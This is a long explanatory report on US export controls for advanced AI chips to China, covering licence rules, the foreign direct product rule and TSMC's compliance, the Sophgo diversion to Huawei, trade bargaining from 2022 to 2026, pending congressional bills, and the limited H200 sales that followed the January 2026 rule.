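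A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery abroad. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to sell these chips to any company with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent has its headquarters there. For example, an exporter needs a licence to sell an H100 to a Singapore business owned by a Beijing-based group, even if the chip will never leave Singapore. This rule reaches further than the Entity List, which can miss subsidiaries of listed companies.

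For a while exporters weren't sure that the headquarters test still applied. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it into the AI diffusion framework, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework. BIS then had to issue guidance confirming that the test still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). When BIS formally repealed the framework in November 2026, it again said the licence requirement for companies covered by the test was in force.

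### How officials judge an application

Applications to sell most 3A090.a chips to China face a presumption of denial. Officials can still refuse applications under case-by-case review, but the standard affects how many companies apply, since few do if they expect a refusal. When BIS eased the standard for some chips in January 2026, it predicted 100 more applications a year for that reason.

Officials have long used the two standards side by side. In 2022 they presumed denial for most Chinese buyers but reviewed applications case by case when the chipmaking goods were going to factories in China with owners based in the United States or certain allied countries.

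The change in January 2026 opened case-by-case review to some chips far above the 3A090 thresholds, including Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires both a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. Memory bandwidth therefore now affects a chip's chances of getting a licence, although it doesn't affect whether the chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b.

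The easier standard covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials still presume denial if a seller wants to send the same H200 to China directly from another country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's branch or subsidiary abroad. On paper, a Chinese company now has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

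## Why do American export rules bind factories in Taiwan?

American export law can cover a chip that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if it never passes through the United States, because TSMC makes it with American equipment. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines. Of the rule's several versions, two matter most for AI chips. One depends on how powerful the chip is, and the other on whether a blacklisted company is involved.

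### From a Chinese design to an American licence

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip with a TPP of 6,000 and orders it from TSMC. The performance version of the rule, which dates from October 2022, covers the chip if the chip itself, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of certain American technology or software. TSMC uses American machines to deposit and etch material on its wafers, so its fabs meet this condition wherever the chip was designed. Few foundries could avoid meeting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2025 that exceeding its performance limits was "extremely challenging" without American technology, software and tools.

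The chip's total processing performance of 6,000 is above the 4,800 limit in entry 3A090.a, so American export law applies to it. Because the customer is Chinese, the chip needs a licence wherever it is delivered. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide scope of this version when it rewrote its rules in November 2026.

The legal duty falls on whoever ships the chip, in this case TSMC, and on any packaging company that sends on the finished product. The customer may still have to get the licence, because TSMC can hold the order until one arrives.

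If the Shenzhen company is marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List, the chip's performance no longer matters. According to a BIS table, this version of the rule can cover any item that a foreign plant makes with the specified American technology. TSMC needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the listed company is a party to the deal, or that the chip will go into something that company makes, buys or orders. In export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case, so a foundry can't protect itself by ignoring the signs. In October 2023 BIS applied this version to 13 Chinese organisations involved in developing AI chips.

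### What TSMC would risk by refusing

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over 56 shipments to SMIC, China's largest foundry. It was the second-highest penalty BIS had ever imposed (BIS, 2026). The goods were worth about $126 million, so the penalty was the legal maximum (Fenwick, *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC*, 2026).

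TSMC could afford even a much larger fine. A billion dollars is about 2.5 percent of what it earned from foundry work in the second quarter of 2026. Losing its American suppliers would be far worse, because a fab needs a steady flow of spare parts, software and servicing. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreigners involved in evading the new restrictions. American officials have good reason to avoid using either measure against TSMC, because doing so would also hurt Nvidia and Apple, which rely on its factories, but TSMC has even more reason to avoid breaking the rules.

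### The break with Huawei

In 2020, TSMC gave up Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company and one of its biggest customers, to comply with an earlier version of the rule. A US ban had cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019, but Huawei had still been able to design its own chips and have TSMC make them.

The Trump administration closed that route in May 2020. Counterpoint Research explained that the new version of the rule covered chips that foundries outside the United States made with certain American equipment to the specifications of Huawei or its blacklisted affiliates. A foundry needed a licence if it knew the chips were going to one of those companies. BIS gave foundries a grace period for chips already in production on 15 May.

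TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei that month. In July it said it would stop shipping to Huawei after mid-September, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020).

TSMC gave up a customer, Huawei, that had accounted for 14 percent of its revenue in 2019, or about $5.1 billion, up from 8 percent the year before. Only Apple, with 23 percent, bought more. These figures come from Gizchina's *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020). SiliconANGLE (2020) cited a higher estimate from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which put Huawei's usual share at 15 to 20 percent.

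TSMC did so while its business was growing. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2020 was almost 29 percent higher than a year earlier, and its profit was 81 percent higher, partly because of demand from 5G networks. Those results still included some deliveries to Huawei, but they suggest that TSMC had other customers to fill its production lines.

### The Sophgo affair

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors, the Ascend 910B, and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Its design matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-mining machine supplier Bitmain.

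In an August 2026 letter to the head of BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company. He said it had ordered the dies in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo had denied doing business with Huawei.

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI-capable chips made at 7 nm or below to China, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal (2025). BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

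TSMC made nearly 3 million of the dies, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, which summarised another part of the Reuters report. Moolenaar's letter cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the wafers were worth about $500 million. Neither figure comes from TSMC's accounts, but both suggest that TSMC supplied the dies on an industrial scale. Huawei used them in its Ascend processors while it had limited access to advanced chipmaking in China.

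Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The $1 billion is the legal maximum if the $500 million estimate is correct, and the final figure could be far lower. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for sending Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, although the maximum penalty would have been over $2.2 billion.

The Commerce Department usually opens such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the alleged violations and calculates a fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. Officials had taken no formal action against TSMC at the time of the Reuters report, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Sixteen months later, Moolenaar still called the $1 billion penalty "potential".

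### How a customer could mislead a foundry

The affair showed how much the performance limits depended on what a customer told the foundry. TSMC knows which process it uses and how large a die is, but not necessarily how fast the finished chip will run. Contracts can forbid a foundry to examine the customer's design file, and even if its engineers can examine the file, they may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

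In 2023, BIS told foundries to treat a product as probably restricted, and to investigate, if it had more than 50 billion transistors and contained high-bandwidth memory. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could also order dies that seemed harmless on their own and have another company package them into a more powerful product.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the default by presuming that logic chips a foundry makes at about 16 nm or below belong in 3A090.a and so need a licence for any destination. Under BIS's original version, a foundry could overcome the presumption with a statement from an approved or authorised designer, or with a transistor count from an approved packaging company or the foundry itself. A foundry that relied on its own count had to package the chip outside Macau and countries under a US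 arms embargo, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

The basic limit of 30 billion transistors applies to the whole packaged product. If two dies of 20 billion transistors each are joined in one package, the total is 40 billion and the presumption still applies. BIS chose manufacturing process and transistor count because companies in the supply chain can check them without relying on the designer's word.

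The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and two Taiwanese firms, MediaTek and Realtek. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China can join this list. BIS reasoned that such companies might face heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The list of approved packagers had 24 companies, including TSMC and Samsung.

Authorised designers have a temporary status meant for companies that BIS has not yet vetted. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and they cannot have a Chinese parent company. They must also give the foundry details about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The vetting form covers warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

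This temporary status was due to become harder to keep in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will keep the status only if it has applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days.

### Fewer ways out since November 2026

For much of 2025 and 2026, companies had reason to wonder whether the foundry rule was fully in force. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement that had first appeared in the AI diffusion framework, which officials were not enforcing. Moolenaar warned that a foundry could take this to mean it no longer had to check its customers, and he asked BIS to clarify. He said that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

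BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), it bars designers from the two routes based on counting transistors if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent based in, China or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The newspaper said the aim was to stop Chinese investors from setting up a shell company in South-East Asia and dividing an AI chip into pieces small enough to pass the transistor test.

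Designers in these countries can now overcome the presumption only with approved or authorised status. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent can apply for approval. A Chinese company can't, so a foundry generally needs a licence to make its advanced logic chips, even those well below the performance limits.

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Chinese designers will generally have to use TSMC's older 28 and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC is also looking more closely at customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes from a subsidiary or intermediary in Taiwan, the United States or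 Europe. Publicly, TSMC has said only that it will comply with the new regulations as applicable.

Another source said that some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until the new rule took effect. If so, the order that followed the Sophgo affair had not ended all such work. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips, and they may have been legal. The new rule should make such access much harder, but it also covers Chinese chips for ordinary uses. Smaller designers that relied on the transistor count will have to seek approval or a licence, or redesign their products for an older process.

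### Bringing the rule into Taiwanese law

Taiwan is preparing to apply similar restrictions itself. Its Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to align local regulations with the foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). The ministry wants to prevent traders from sending advanced chips and AI servers through Taiwan to China and other restricted countries.

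TSMC already has a strong interest in obeying the American rule. A small trading company that resells a few servers has much less to lose from an American blacklist, and Taiwanese authorities are better placed to inspect its shipments. Taiwan's government also has reason to act, because BIS said in the November rule that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for advanced chips.

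## Why have the rules been tightened and loosened since 2022?

The Biden administration kept adding to the chip rules. The Trump administration has tightened some and relaxed others, and several of its changes followed talks with China about minerals and tariffs. The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the rules since October 2022, though it has come "in fits and starts".

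### Additions under Biden

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, BIS extended the controls to Nvidia's redesigned chips and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. By then Huawei had begun selling a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, which showed that Chinese foundries were still advancing with machines they already had. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of standalone high-bandwidth memory, added 24 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

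China asked for looser controls during these years and didn't get them. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said after visiting Beijing in August 2023 that she had refused a request to reduce them because the United States did not negotiate over national security.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS extended the controls to almost the whole world. Officials worried that Chinese developers would get chips through third countries, and that companies would build the largest AI data centres outside the United States and its closest allies. The AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three tiers:

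- Eighteen close partners, including Taiwan, Japan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, among them India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, faced a cap.
- China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely shut out.

The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, and companies that met strict security conditions could get separate allowances. An American cloud company could qualify for an allowance covering many countries, but had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned parameters) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

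Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. Morrison Foerster also cites protests from industry and American partners. The administration promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one.

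The replacement was the data-centre rule of 19 November 2026, which also removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing products. It replaced worldwide licensing with the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for users with American headquarters or an American parent.

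### China's minerals and the H20

China has its own chokepoint in critical materials. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets. Two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics.

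China began to use this position against the chip controls in earnest in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after BIS issued its memory and equipment rule. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May, Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets.

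China's restrictions do damage faster than America's. A carmaker that runs out of magnets stops production within weeks, while a Chinese AI developer that can't buy new chips still has its old ones and falls behind over months or years. This gives Beijing an advantage in a short negotiation, even if the American controls do more damage in the end.

Also in April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In late May, after accusing China of holding back minerals it had promised to release, the administration also restricted sales of chip-design software.

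Washington soon reversed both decisions. Negotiators meeting in London in June agreed to resume rare-earth shipments. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July, less than six weeks after imposing them, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised it H20 licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the trade deal included the H20 along with the magnets. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip".

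The government then asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 the companies agreed to pay 15 percent in return for licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a licence application. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation to implement it.

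The deal also covered few sales. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and 15 percent of that would be about $7.5 million.

### The truce of October 2025

The next dispute began over a gap in the Entity List, which does not cover listed companies' separate subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. The rule added their stakes together, so a business owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would be covered. The rule could have restricted thousands of Chinese companies at once.

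China responded nine days later with export controls modelled on America's. Like the foreign direct product rule, they extended to goods made in other countries. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, a requirement that could have applied to ASML and TSMC. Officials would judge applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nm or below, or for AI research with possible military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods.

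Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to relax some of their trade measures at a meeting in South Korea on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China suspended its October controls for a year, promised to buy American soybeans and soon suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony as well. China's April 2025 licence requirements for rare earths and the American limits on chip performance stayed in place. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced generation at the time, according to ABC News.

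Less than six weeks later, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He said that he had told Xi and that Xi had responded favourably (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025)).

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. In Washington, on 24 September, they extended the truce, due to expire in November, by two months. They left technology restrictions, tariffs and rare-earth supplies for later talks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling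 short.

Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of an April 2025 ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations. The ministry linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

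Six days later BIS released the data-centre rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still embraced Trump at the airport when he arrived in Shenzhen. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials blamed the new restrictions on divisions inside the administration. In her view, that gave them a reason to stay close to Trump himself. The two leaders met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

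### Who wants what

The administration has no single position. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, led the push to sell advanced chips to China, arguing that sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese rivals from trying harder to catch up (Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled*). This commercial and strategic argument for looser rules would apply even if China offered nothing in return.

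Officials who want tighter rules gained influence in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally presents its rules as its own, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the data-centre rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The wording suggests that the Commerce Department wanted to distance itself from the rule. Departments sometimes change sides, as Bessent's Treasury had helped to trade away the H20 controls the year before. Lutnick still has considerable influence over how the new rule works, because it gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

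Nvidia has mostly argued for looser controls. It wants to sell in one of the world's largest markets, and Huang has long said that Chinese developers should build on American technology. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The act, which the Senate had included in its version of the bill, would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and certain other countries. At the hearing in December 2026, the Republican senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now claimed to support it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang said he did not recall the remark.

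Some of Nvidia's customers disagree with the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been the most outspoken AI laboratory in favour of strict controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that chips were the main thing that could keep China from matching American AI. OpenAI took a softer line that spring, proposing to keep the Diffusion Rule's tiers but let more countries into the top one. American laboratories also have a commercial interest in the controls, which weaken Chinese competitors and may leave American ones more chips. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made the point about supply in ARI's *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*, arguing that every advanced chip sold abroad is one the United States cannot use.

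Members of both parties in Congress support tighter rules. Banks introduced the Senate's AI OVERWATCH Act in April 2026 with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and two more senators from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the bill as partly a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy.

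### The bills before Congress

Lawmakers have attached three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A fourth bill, on remote access, has moved separately. The table draws on Faisal for the terms of the first three.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | In the House text of the defence bill |
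| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | In the House text of the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules | In the House text of the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote use of restricted chips in the same way as exports | Passed by the House in January 2026; not one of the three bills in the defence package |

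The three bills advanced slowly at first. By July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three and Senate negotiators planned to add them to their defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. In August, the White House opposed them, while three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders to keep them in the defence bill (Semafor).

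Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, first backed the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Five days later, Bloomberg reported that the House defense bill contained all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).

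Former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should keep the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Negotiators softened one provision that worried foreign toolmakers. Under the MATCH Act, a company such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work.

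The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the president through an 18-month ban and a 30-day review of licences, and the ban is the stronger limit. The review would give Congress time to object to a licence, but the president could normally veto a measure to block one. Unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override him, the review would mainly delay sales and make them public.

### A bargaining chip?

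Critics say the administration has turned a security policy into something to trade, and the events of 2025 support them. Washington restricted design software and lifted the restriction once China agreed to release minerals, and Bessent openly described the H20 controls as a negotiating tool. The Affiliates Rule is an even clearer case. When BIS extended the rule's suspension in November 2026, it gave the dates and its legal authority but did not argue that subsidiaries of blacklisted companies had become less of a risk.

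Yet the administration has not traded everything. It has kept Blackwell chips out of every deal with China so far, and the 2023 performance thresholds have stayed in place through the tariff war, the truce and all three meetings of 2026. It also released the data-centre rule four days before the Shenzhen meeting, possibly to have something to trade, but Trump left Shenzhen without giving it up.

Security concerns therefore still seem to set an upper limit, but the limit has risen. The H20 had about 15 percent of the processing performance of the H100, the best chip Nvidia sold when it designed the H20. The H200 has about 44 percent of the B200's. China may now apply for a stronger chip, even relative to the best American one, than it could buy freely under the 2023 rule, though it needs a licence and must accept conditions. A wish to preserve a relative lead could justify allowing somewhat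 stronger chips as Nvidia's improve, but it doesn't explain why the gap should shrink. Sacks's argument about limiting Huawei's growth and Nvidia's lobbying explain that better.

The president can currently change the limit again through licensing policy. If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes, he will not be able to offer China Blackwell chips for at least 18 months, but he could still bargain with weaker chips and the Affiliates Rule. The rule's suspension and the truce both end on 10 January 2027.

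## What happened when the United States allowed Nvidia's H200 to be sold to China?

In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China. The decision relaxed the chip controls more than any earlier change, but it led to few sales. The US government took until May to approve about ten buyers. The Chinese government then let in only a small share of the chips, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. Supporters and opponents of chip sales had both predicted the effects of such a decision, and what happened supports some of their predictions better than others.

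### The terms of the January rule

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2026 opened the Chinese market to the H200 only conditionally. The chip falls under the rule's limits on total processing performance (21,000) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second), but an export application gets case-by-case review only if the exporter also certifies that it meets the regulation's other conditions.

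One is a cap on volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000. Because the cap counts past sales, it is high for a chip that has been popular for years. It also discourages Nvidia from designing another chip just for China, like the H20, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

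The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States. This is hard to check because TSMC's production lines for AI chips, including the H200, are fully booked, so almost any wafer used for a Chinese order could in principle have gone to an American one.

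Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample that it picks from the batch. The tests should catch chips that are more powerful than declared, but they can't show where the chips will end up.

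The buyer must screen its own customers to keep out military and blacklisted users. It must also describe its physical security to the exporter and name anyone from China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will rent the chips over a network. BIS relies on the buyer to report this information.

If the buyer runs a cloud business, it also may not share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would seem to stop Alibaba, which rents out computing power, from releasing a model trained on H200s for anyone to download, as it has done with many of its models. BIS reserves the right to check what exporters certify, but it would struggle to find out which chips a Chinese company had used to train a particular model.

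### An import duty on exported chips

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the shortest route to China would be across the Taiwan Strait. But the January rule limited the easier review to exports from the United States and required the tests to take place there, so the chips had to enter the United States first, and the government could tax them as imports.

The tax took effect on 15 January, the same day as the licensing rule. It is a Section 232 tariff, an import duty that the president can impose on grounds of national security. It applies to chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Chips for American data centres are exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors*. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the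 rule, according to Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation does not allow drawback on this tariff. The US Treasury therefore keeps 25 percent of the declared value of an H200 that is tested in the United States and then shipped to Shanghai.

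This arrangement looks legally safer than the 2025 deal in which Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay a 15 percent share of revenue. Bans on export taxes and licence fees cast doubt on that deal, but they do not stop the government from taxing imports. A court could still rule that an import duty aimed at chips bound for export is effectively an export tax.

The duty has also raised more money. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If it declared them at their sale price, the duty would be $600 million, compared with about $7.5 million for a 15 percent share of its H20 sales in the same quarter a year earlier.

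### From the first licences to the halt

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but none had received any. In mid-July it also approved a unit of the telecommunications company ZTE and two other firms to buy advanced Nvidia and AMD chips. These details come from AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report on a congressional hearing where Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said there had been "minimal exports" so far. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also called the quantity "trivial".

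ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s that summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* described these as the first meaningful shipments to the mainland, citing the Financial Times. American licences allowed each company up to 100,000.

By early November, several big Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

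The figure of 600,000 comes from anonymous sources, but Nvidia's accounts roughly indicate who owned the chips. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, or less than $1 billion. Adding the next quarter's $2.4 billion brings the six-month total to less than $3.4 billion. If that had paid for all 600,000 chips, the price would have been under $6,000 each, less than a tenth of what Northwestern Polytechnical University paid for its two H200s in October. Nvidia therefore can't have booked sales for most of the stockpile by then, and probably still owned much of it. If Nvidia exported the whole stockpile under the January rule, the volume cap also implies that American customers had received at least 1.2 million H200s.

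On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. Jensen Huang had resigned five days earlier over reports about his personal conduct. Kress did not give a reason for the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She also said Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. The forecast alone would mean little, because in August Nvidia had forecast no revenue from data-centre processors in China and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

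Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to stop sending more chips, since hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong. Politics may also have contributed. The halt came within days of the new American rule on data centres abroad. On the same day, Nvidia set up a committee of directors to oversee export controls and national security. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

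Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November after Trump intervened on his behalf. Shipments do not appear to have resumed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026), published two days later, listed the halt among the changes he would find at the company. Huang defended licensed sales in prepared remarks to two House committees on 1 December, but EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* mentions no plan to restart shipments.

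### Why Beijing held back chips its companies wanted

Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to a person cited by AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips, still off limits to China, cost more than 20 million yuan.

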